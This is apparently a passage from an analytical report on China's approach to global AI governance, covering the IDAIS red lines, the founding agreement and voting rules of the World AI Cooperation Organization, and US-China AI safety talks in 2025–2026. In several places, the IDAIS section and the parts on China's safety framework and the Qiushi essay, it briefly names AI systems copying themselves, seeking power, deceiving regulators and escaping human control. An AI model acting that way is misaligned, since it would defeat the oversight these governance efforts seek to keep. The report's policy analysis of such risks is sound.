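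|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Developers show regulators that a system will not cross red lines; if it does, they shut down every copy | Governments cooperate to keep the ability to shut systems down |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Governments register models and training runs above set thresholds | Auditors check national rules, and access to world markets depends on the result |
| Venice, September 2024 | Developers prove their systems safe; governments require outside audits | A body of national safety authorities promotes minimum rules and may later set methods of verification |
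| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers test and monitor advanced models before and after release | A body coordinates standards and verification for global red lines |
| London, 2026 | Developers strengthen safeguards | Governments work together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Oxford entry draws on *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, Russell's research centre. The London entry draws on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

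IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, lists five red lines that no AI system should be able to cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking undue power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, and deceiving its makers or regulators about any of the other four.

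The Venice statement, reprinted in full in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, describes how enforcement might work. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would submit a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the probability of harm is low. The government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. The international body would ensure that states adopted at least model registration, disclosure and tripwires, and might later restrict market access for countries that fell short.

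Under this design, officials and independent auditors in China and the United States would examine their own country's companies, and the international auditors in the Beijing statement would check each country's regulations. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise their airlines but leaves inspection of the airlines to the governments. China would benefit because foreigners would deal mostly with its regulators. However, a government could protect its own laboratories, especially where they work for its armed forces. The Venice signatories recognized this problem and wanted research on methods that would let states check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

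Some of these ideas conflict with Beijing's official positions. Closing markets to countries with inadequate rules would look to many Chinese officials like another exclusive arrangement. The Venice statement also mentions devices built into AI chips as a possible means of verification. Chinese regulators, who suspected a backdoor in Nvidia's H20, would probably distrust them. They might be more willing to accept a device that an international team had designed and tested, and the signatories asked for international work of that kind.

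Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. In their work on red lines, Zeng, Guan and colleagues want limits on both AI systems and the people who build them. Zeng signed the Venice statement in September 2024, though signing a joint statement does not commit him to every line of it. That same month, the UN advisory body on which he sat declined to recommend an international AI agency for the time being. The two positions are compatible if the body proposed in the Venice statement began as a forum for national regulators and gained its powers later.

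### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fullest Chinese reply is *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025) by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A state social science fund supported the research, but that does not make it government policy.

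Su and Jia's most original point is that neither the regulator nor the developer of an AI system can say in advance what form the harm will take, a condition they call "common ignorance". With nuclear technology, they argue, the regulator knows what the danger is but not where it is, so inspectors can search for enriched uranium or plutonium. Adding inspectors would not help with AI if nobody could tell them what to look for.

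Su and Jia also object to the nuclear model because AI spreads differently and involves more parties. Nuclear weapons came out of secret laboratories and require rare materials and large plants, while AI depends on shared code and has uses in every industry. They argue that strict controls on AI could therefore hold back useful work and widen the gap between countries. Washington and Moscow could run a non-proliferation system largely between themselves, but AI also involves companies, standards bodies and many other states. Su and Jia expect a patchwork of institutions and suggest food safety as a better model than nuclear control.

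They also fear that a nuclear-style regime would bring back a two-tier system, reminding countries of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers. Governments that expected to end up in the lower tier would hurry to develop AI before the rules took hold, starting the race the regime was meant to prevent.

This fear is reasonable, but China might not be in the lower class. It qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Xue says perhaps only China and the United States now have the resources to build the largest models. That remark also weakens Su and Jia's claim that AI is relatively easy to develop. Copying and using a model is easy, but training one at the frontier takes enormous numbers of chips, which inspectors could count.

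*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a Western proposal, defends the comparison with the IAEA by pointing to that agency's history. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They later became extensive, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency. An AI agency could likewise start small. On disagreement about the risks, the proposal finds that the main governments already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security. The IDAIS red lines also partly address the problem of common ignorance by giving inspectors five things to test for, but the Venice signatories concede that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model.

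The rest of the Western proposal would confirm Su and Jia's suspicions. It recommends an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI, alongside the inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the allies would build the most advanced systems while the agency monitored everyone else.

Su and Jia want regulators to control the components that allow AI to spread, rather than finished products. Chips and model weights are obvious candidates, but the AI Diffusion Rule covered both, and Su and Jia condemn that rule as a Cold War blockade. They do not explain how an international body could control the same items fairly, or who would inspect whom.

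### Verification and thresholds

Dong Ting writes for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu founded. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide which abilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how to run independent checks "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can run it. Dong does not expect verification to take politics out of AI, since governments would still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data came from. The aim is to make deception harder and more expensive.

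Cai would accept common methods for testing whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or departs from human aims. Governments would also notify each other of serious accidents. But Cai thinks early cooperation is unlikely on core model abilities, training data, advanced chips or military uses. An inspector checking a limit on training would need information about at least the first three.

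None of these authors suggests a figure for a computing threshold. The Beijing signatories would register models above a threshold of either computing power or capability, while the warning levels in the Venice statement depend on capability alone. Su and Jia argue that computing power became a bottleneck only with large language models, and that another technical approach could make it a poor guide to danger again. Capability thresholds would stay useful for longer but are harder to measure, and the Tsinghua institute complains that governments still lack a common yardstick.

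### How far these views reach policy

Xue, Zeng, Yao and Fu all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment finds the association's claim of government support credible but its exact relationship to the state unclear. Carnegie also credits international meetings and statements with making AI safety a respectable subject for Chinese policy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from Chinese scientists, including Yao's remark that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI is an American group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, so it had reason to select the most alarmed scientists.

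Participants in the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but it does not name them or say what they promised. CISS and the Brookings Institution have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019.

The official texts are a better test of influence. China's July 2025 action plan proposed that countries recognise each other's safety assessments, as the Venice signatories had suggested ten months earlier. The signatories may have inspired this, although mutual recognition is also common in trade agreements. The plan did not adopt their proposals for international audits or market penalties. Di's preference for open models and developing countries is much closer to official policy, but that policy predates the essay, so Di may have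 been explaining it rather than shaping it.

The available writing probably makes Chinese experts look more cooperative than they are. Many of them were addressing foreigners, in China Daily, at international meetings or in the US Capitol, while the longest argument against a nuclear-style agency for AI appeared in a Chinese academic journal. Published work also gives little idea of what the armed forces think. To join an AI authority with inspectors, China's leaders might have to overrule their military experts, as they did over the test-ban treaty.

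## The World AI Cooperation Organization agreement of July 2026

The agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is stronger evidence of what the Chinese government wants than scholars' designs for international bodies, because the government proposed the organization, invited the signatories, hosts the headquarters and ratified first. In a commentary on the agreement's main clauses, Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, calls the organization a project that one state devised and has so far carried out.

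### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) describes its aim as "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance of AI. Xi Jinping raised the subject with Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026 officials told reporters that they were speeding up work on the organization. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's foreign-language channel, presented the plan as a response to developing countries that wanted to close the digital divide.

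Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The senior signatories included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and a deputy head of Russia's presidential office, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia and a few Latin American states. Most of the governments that came to Shanghai did not sign, since the AI conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

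Eight more countries joined at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* says they acceded, while Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) says they signed. A state that accedes is normally bound at once, while a signatory must still ratify. Eight accessions would have been more than enough to bring the agreement into force that summer. Chinese officials said in November that China was the first to ratify, so the eight almost certainly only signed.

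On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. He did not name the newest one.

### Two of three ratifications

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. That was 113 days after the signing. The same legislature has had the nuclear test-ban treaty before it for more than two decades without ratifying it. The Shanghai agreement probably moved faster mainly because it restricts nothing, while the test-ban treaty would restrict China's weapons.

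Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. The agreement needs three ratifications, and no third had become public by early December 2026, so it was probably not yet in force. In November, Guo still described the organization as under preparation.

The WAICO agreement needs any three states to take effect, whereas the test-ban treaty needs 44 named states, a protection China had wanted. China did not need that protection for WAICO because membership does not put it at a disadvantage against a country that stays out.

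### Purposes, functions and organs

In Magliveras's summary, Article 2 sets out four purposes for members: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to create "an open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for it, to narrow the gap in access to it, and to deal with its risks together. The quoted phrase comes almost unchanged from China's 2024 resolution at the UN, where it expressed a long-standing grievance about export controls. None of the governments responsible for the main chip controls has signed the agreement, so the clause is unlikely to get China any more chips.

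The foreign ministry also describes the organization's vision as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy that officials have long used for the Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure. Governments that sign a text that uses such language help to make it normal, which is much of what Beijing means by institutional discourse power.

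Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and lists what it may do:

- match members that need AI products and services with members that can supply them;
- help members build up their skills and capacity;
- align AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice;
- support joint research and an open-source ecosystem;
- promote global governance of AI in line with the work under way at the UN;
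- cooperate with other international organizations.

One of the four purposes is to deal with AI risks, but no item on this list is a safety task. Safety work would have to fall under research or the alignment of rules and standards. The support for open source also suggests less emphasis on control, since nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

WAICO will have only two organs, a Council of all the members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai, which carries them out. The Council meets in plenary once a year. It elects its own chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and it may set up subsidiary bodies and admit observers. Unlike the IMF, WAICO has no smaller executive board with reserved seats to run it from week to week. That is good for equality, but a Council that meets annually leaves a lot to the permanent staff. The identity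 and nationality of the Secretariat's head will therefore matter more than the chair's, as with the committees that write technical standards. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, reported in the summer that the leadership was still undecided.

Any state may apply to join, and Article 10 sets no conditions. But the Council must approve each application, so the first few members to ratify will have some control over who joins later. A member may leave on a year's written notice and must pay what it owes. The notice period is longer than the three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though WAICO's obligations are much lighter.

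### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, the Council decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a proposal passes with the support of two thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two thirds of all members are present. Each member has one vote, and neither the host nor the largest contributor has a veto. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, by contrast, China can block the biggest decisions alone.

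Magliveras works out that with 29 members, any 13 could carry a decision. That figure is slightly too low. Two thirds of 29 is 19.33, and since a third of a government cannot attend, the quorum is 20. Two thirds of 20 is 13.33, so a proposal needs 14 votes, because 13 out of 20 is only 65 percent. The same method gives these results for other sizes of membership:

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all members vote | Votes against that would then block |
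|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Only countries that have ratified count as members, so the first row is likely to apply first. With three members, two would form a quorum, and both would have to agree to a decision because two thirds of two is 1.33. Magliveras's warning that one could decide alone is therefore incorrect.

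Magliveras's figures could still be right if some members abstain. In UN practice, "present and voting" covers only those who vote for or against. If WAICO's Council adopts the same reading, an abstaining member counts toward the quorum but not toward the vote. At a meeting of 20 with one abstention, 19 members vote and 13 are enough. With five abstentions at the same meeting, ten votes would carry a decision in an organization of 29. At a meeting of two, one vote would be enough if the other member abstained, though abstaining in that case would be close to agreeing. Magliveras's broader worry holds even after the correction, because an organization that starts work with two or three members would be hard to tell from a bilateral arrangement.

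China can lose a vote under these rules. In a Council of three, the other two members could outvote it, and in a Council of 38 it would need 12 allies to block a proposal that everyone else supported. This protection is weaker than what China demanded over test-ban inspections in 1996. But the Council decides on programmes, budgets and new members, and losing such a vote would do China little harm. China can also influence decisions before a vote, since it hosts the staff and will supply much of the technology.

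### Who pays

The Council will set annual dues on a scale based on members' contribution classes at the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes, from 50 units down to one, plus a half-unit class for the least developed countries. Magliveras finds this choice of model puzzling.

A country in the top postal class pays a hundred times as much as one in the lowest. In the UN's regular budget, China pays about 20 percent and the poorest members pay 0.001 percent, a ratio of about 20,000 to one. Under a postal scale, China would therefore pay less relative to its poorest partners than it already accepts paying at the UN. The Council may adjust the dues for members' level of development and ability to pay, so the final scale could differ a good deal.

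Besides dues, Article 9 allows WAICO to take contributions from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and to earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organization's purposes. These safeguards are sensible, but a Council of mostly poor countries would find it hard to turn down a large donation of computing power from a Chinese cloud company, even if the donation tied them to that company's systems. Unlike at the IMF, voting power at WAICO does not depend on how much money a member contributes, but donors could still shape what the organization does by choosing which projects to fund.

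### What the agreement leaves out

Magliveras's account of the clauses includes no inspections, licensing of models, binding safety rules or penalties for a member that ignores the Council. It also includes no duty to report on large training runs or to notify others of accidents. WAICO would clearly exercise one of the powers a global AI authority might have, capacity-building, and would do some work on standards.

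Magliveras thinks it might grow into more. He imagines the Council adopting legally binding principles on AI without a new treaty, which UN negotiators would then find hard to ignore. This seems unlikely under the current agreement. The relevant function is to align and coordinate members' rules, and binding outvoted members by a two-thirds vote would be hard to reconcile with Beijing's own doctrine of sovereign equality.

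The absence of inspection from the agreement is weak evidence that Beijing rejects inspection in principle. China is the only WAICO member that trains models near the frontier, so inspectors would have spent their time in Chinese data centres while American companies, outside the agreement, went uninspected. Even a Chinese government willing to accept mutual inspection with the United States would have left inspection out of this agreement. China could, however, have included obligations that would not have exposed its secrets, such as a duty to warn other members of serious AI accidents. That omission is harder to explain except by a wish to keep members' obligations light.

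The restriction to civilian uses fits China's reluctance to endorse detailed texts on military AI, and it also made the agreement easier for other governments to sign. The boundary will be hard to maintain in practice, because a general-purpose model that writes software for a bank can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's network.

### The mediation organization as a precedent

A year earlier, China had founded the International Organization for Mediation in much the same way. The organization helps governments, and in some cases companies, settle disputes. Most of the 33 countries that signed its convention on 30 May 2025 were developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none were G7 members. China's legislature ratified the convention within a month, and it took effect that August after three ratifications. The organization opened in Hong Kong in October under Teresa Cheng,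 a former justice secretary of the territory.

| | International Organization for Mediation | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Hong Kong, May 2025 | Shanghai, July 2026 |
| First signatories | 33 | 29 |
| Ratifications needed | 3 | 3 |
| China's ratification | Within one month | Within four months |
| In force | About three months after signing | Probably not yet, after more than four months |
| Power over members | None without their consent | None beyond dues |

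In both cases China chose a field in which it considered the existing institutions unfair, put the new body's headquarters in a Chinese city, opened membership to every state and gave the body no power to compel. The mediation body's first head came from the host's side, which may indicate how WAICO will be staffed. SESEC sees a further parallel in the World Data Organization in Beijing, and describes Beijing and Shanghai as a pair of hubs, with data governance in the north and AI in the south.

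The comparison is limited because mediation works only when both parties want it, so a mediator doesn't need coercive powers. Without such powers, an AI body can train officials and circulate standards, but it cannot stop a dangerous training run.

### Who stayed away

The 37 countries that SESEC lists do not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia or any member of the European Union. Also missing are Singapore, the Philippines, and three members of the BRICS group: India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference about using AI against fraud and trafficking.

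Magliveras attributes the European absence to the EU's own AI Act, and adds that the promoters were not seeking Western members anyway. Domestic rules cannot be the whole reason, since European governments with strict laws join many international bodies. The presence of Russia, Belarus and Iran among the founding members probably deterred them more. The United States rejects global governance of AI altogether and has an official policy of countering Chinese influence in international organizations. Any one of three facts would be enough to explain India's absence: it has a disputed border with China, it held its own AI summit in February 2026, and it signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November.

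Western governments have not done much better with their own treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization larger than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Magliveras notes that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

Some governments have joined both American and Chinese arrangements. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in late June 2026, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The Kazakh weekly Ak Zhaiyk reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host the new organization's first meeting in Astana and proposed hosting a regional office. The State Department was responding to this kind of dual membership when it warned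 partners against it in its draft letter of August. For a middle-sized country, though, joining both is the obvious choice as long as both sides allow it.

SESEC reports a Chinese research centre's estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Ordinary estimates put their share of the population lower, at about 40 percent, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. Most of the governments the organization speaks for are also not members, since the Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, includes over 130 countries.

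### Guterres in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

Chinese media treated this as an endorsement. It does show that Secretary-General Guterres did not regard the new body as a rival to discourage, and his remark about a handful of countries supports Beijing's complaint about exclusive clubs. But he cannot commit the UN's members, and he had also attended the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris. WAICO remains outside the UN system, as Caixin Global points out, and its link to the UN is a promise to work toward the same goals.

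Guterres also asked for more than the agreement contains. According to Caixin Global, he called for mutually recognized governance standards covering model testing, risk identification and legal liability. He said the UN would soon propose its own fund for AI development, which could compete with WAICO for donors. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so WAICO will have to establish its relations with the UN under his successor.

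### A service, a sales channel or a caucus

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to countries that others have left out. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in November that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and that existing efforts are fragmented. The complaint about representation is fair, but a new organization outside the UN adds to the fragmentation unless its work actually feeds into the UN's.

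Some of the demand for help is real. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the Shanghai conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Xi offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. That is 1,000 training places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's 37 members other than China if no other country took any. This would be useful to a small ministry, but it would not change a country's place in the AI economy. The offers also came from China rather than WAICO, which does not yet have a budget.

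A less flattering interpretation is that the organization will mostly arrange for other members to use Chinese products, because its first function under Article 3 is to match supply with demand and China has most of the supply. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road, and calls it an open question whether members will get genuine pluralism or simply adopt Chinese-led standards. SESEC has an interest in the answer because European standards bodies compete with Chinese ones, but the concern is reasonable. China's commerce ministry has already promised easier technology exports for joint projects among members. The support for open-source models makes members less dependent on the companies that made the models, because members can download and adapt them. They would still need chips and data centres to run the models, and Chinese firms sell those too.

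Others expect WAICO to act as a caucus, in which China and its partners agree on positions before UN talks. Magliveras cites Basu, who warns of this, and a Russian commentator who suggests that the organization is an offshoot of BRICS. The agreement gives the caucus idea some support, since it lists building "policy consensus" among the organization's functions. But the 38 members make up only a fifth of the UN General Assembly. They could not pass a resolution alone, and with every member voting they would need 27 more votes to block one that required a two-thirds majority. They also may not vote together, since Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan all want good relations with Washington. The absence of India, Egypt and the Emirates from the published list weakens the link with BRICS.

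These accounts are compatible, since a government can train foreign officials, sell them cloud services and ask for their votes at the same time. The agreement's clauses fit the first two accounts better than the third. A caucus needs no founding treaty and only a small secretariat, as with the Group of 77 at the UN, while a body that runs courses, matches buyers with suppliers and receives corporate gifts needs premises, a larger staff and a bank account. The choice of suppliers for the first projects, and the Council's response if a member asks it to buy from a non-Chinese supplier, will be a better guide to WAICO's character than the signatories' statements in Shanghai.

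## Fears of losing control of AI and talks with Washington, 2025–2026

The agreement that founded WAICO does not deal with AI systems that escape human control, although Chinese officials have written about that danger more often since 2025. If they take it seriously, they might accept outside limits that China's older objections would rule out. Real limits would also need American agreement, so any change in China's position is most likely to appear in its talks with Washington.

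### What China set up in 2025

China's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version on 15 September 2025. The 2024 text already listed the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also proposed five grades of risk, based on where a system operates, how capable it is and how many people use it.

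The framework is non-binding guidance, though regulators can later turn such guidance into binding standards. It also covers more than its English title suggests, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Most of the text concerns more familiar problems such as data leaks, biased output and illegal content. The revision also warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to every product built on it, which is awkward for a government that promotes open models abroad.

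The China AI Safety and Development Association, the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, debuted around the Paris summit in February 2025. Unlike Britain's institute, a government body whose staff test advanced models, it is a network of existing universities and research institutes, with no known power to demand access to a company's model. The Carnegie Endowment found that the association's main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. It gives foreign scientists someone to talk to, but it is not yet a regulator that could carry out an international agreement.

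In 2025 China also added AI safety to its national emergency plan, and in April Xi told the Politburo that the country needed systems for early warning and emergency response. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks when researchers at Anthropic warned in 2026 that AI could escape control and even cause human extinction.

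### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, the party journal Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan, probably a pen name. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid gains in ability, AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

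The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Overall, Qing argues that such dangers cross borders faster than any one government can contain them.

Qing makes the familiar charge that "certain countries" have stretched the idea of security, imposed round after round of export controls and formed small clubs outside the UN. According to Qing, this has steadily lowered trust between the major powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The essay does not use the word hegemony, and its passage on export controls does not name the United States, but it treats American controls as one reason why governments cannot deal with the danger together.

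The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing wants governments to share tools for detecting risks, build systems for monitoring and emergency response, and set safety red lines. Qing also wants richer countries to provide computing power and training to poorer ones, and each state to be free to choose its own form of regulation without having a single template imposed on it. Qing recommends that international work start with subjects of "low sensitivity", such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and use the UN and WAICO to bring rules and standards closer together.

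Cooperation on flood warnings might build trust, but it would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control. Qing does not say where the red lines should be or who would check that a laboratory respected them. Qing criticises existing arrangements for weak enforcement, yet proposes no inspectors and asks only for more dialogue and compatible rules.

Qiushi's website published a shorter version on 27 November, eight days after Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. It keeps the sentence about human survival but omits the complaint about export controls, because it reproduces only the essay's opening part, on the challenges, and links to the rest. The omission is therefore not evidence of a softer line. The editors chose to circulate the warning twice to Chinese officials, who have no say over the export controls.

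### How the official talks began

Envoys from the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments held no second round of AI talks under Biden.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to meet, but a Chinese security official could cite it to argue that China should say little in the talks.

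On 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese delegation to New York to meet US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that most of the agenda was about trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the AI part the two countries' first dialogue on the subject under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The two sides had already discussed AI in July, when Chinese officials defended distillation to the Americans.

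Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths rather than guard against each other. He proposed continuing to discuss AI's risks and benefits, preventing its misuse and keeping the technology under human control. Xi was probably referring to export controls when he spoke of guarding against each other, so he raised that old complaint alongside the newer fear of losing control of AI.

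The visit produced the standing dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the resulting working groups. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, calls it an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange, "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

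### What each side wanted to discuss

In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, described the Chinese agenda after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") begins with definitions. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.

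They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. Yuyuan Tantian adds that failing to report must have consequences. This goes beyond anything in the WAICO agreement, but a state-media account can propose an idea without committing the negotiators to it.

Bessent described a similar agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

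Both agendas left difficult questions open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A laboratory that discovers a model copying itself onto outside computers may not know for days how serious the problem is. Early reporting would give the other government more time to protect its networks, but would also reveal a weakness in the laboratory's security.

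### Shenzhen, and two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The new American limit on Chinese companies' remote access to chips took effect the same day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour of friendly talks that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

The Americans reported much firmer results on AI than the Chinese did. The table compares Xinhua's readout with Trump's remarks to reporters in Washington, quoted by Sputnik, and Bessent's television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

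| Subject | American account | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | No mention |
| Safety rules | The two countries will draw them up together | More "communication and coordination" to prevent risks |
| Human control | AI should not act autonomously in major military operations | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |
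| Next step | No details | A general action plan for stable relations, with no section on AI announced |

The missing military agreement is the most important difference. After the 2024 meeting with Biden, the Chinese government confirmed the understanding on nuclear weapons in its own statement. In 2026 it did not confirm Bessent's version, although its June white paper had called for human control over weapons at all times. Beijing may have regarded the exchange as a restatement of principle, or Bessent may have made a conversation sound like a deal. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is too uncertain to count as a commitment.

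Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is compatible with his promise of joint rules if he meant rules for the United States and China only.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session separately from the leaders' meeting. An article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the session as due that month. Abiri points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. By early December neither government had published a common definition of major risk, a reporting deadline or a testing requirement. The leaders expect to meet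 again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The unofficial channel

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution began holding talks in 2019, before the official talks started, and have met more regularly. In these "track two" talks, scholars and former officials explore ideas without binding their governments. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who led Brookings at the time, wrote in 2020 about targets that might be put off limits to AI-enabled weapons. In 2024 the participants published a glossary of AI terms in Chinese and English.

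A glossary is a modest result for five years of meetings, but negotiators who want to report a "loss of control" must know whether the Chinese and English terms cover the same events, which is the first item on Yuyuan Tantian's agenda. The participants had also discussed AI and nuclear command before the leaders' statement of 2024 and may have helped to prepare it, though officials in both countries had their own reasons to want such a statement.

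### Two countries, or all of them

Beijing's talks with Washington are hard to reconcile with its claim that all states should decide together. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported. A dialogue between the two strongest AI powers excludes all other states. Xi also chaired the first joint meeting of the Chinese, American and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, so he evidently accepts small meetings that include China.

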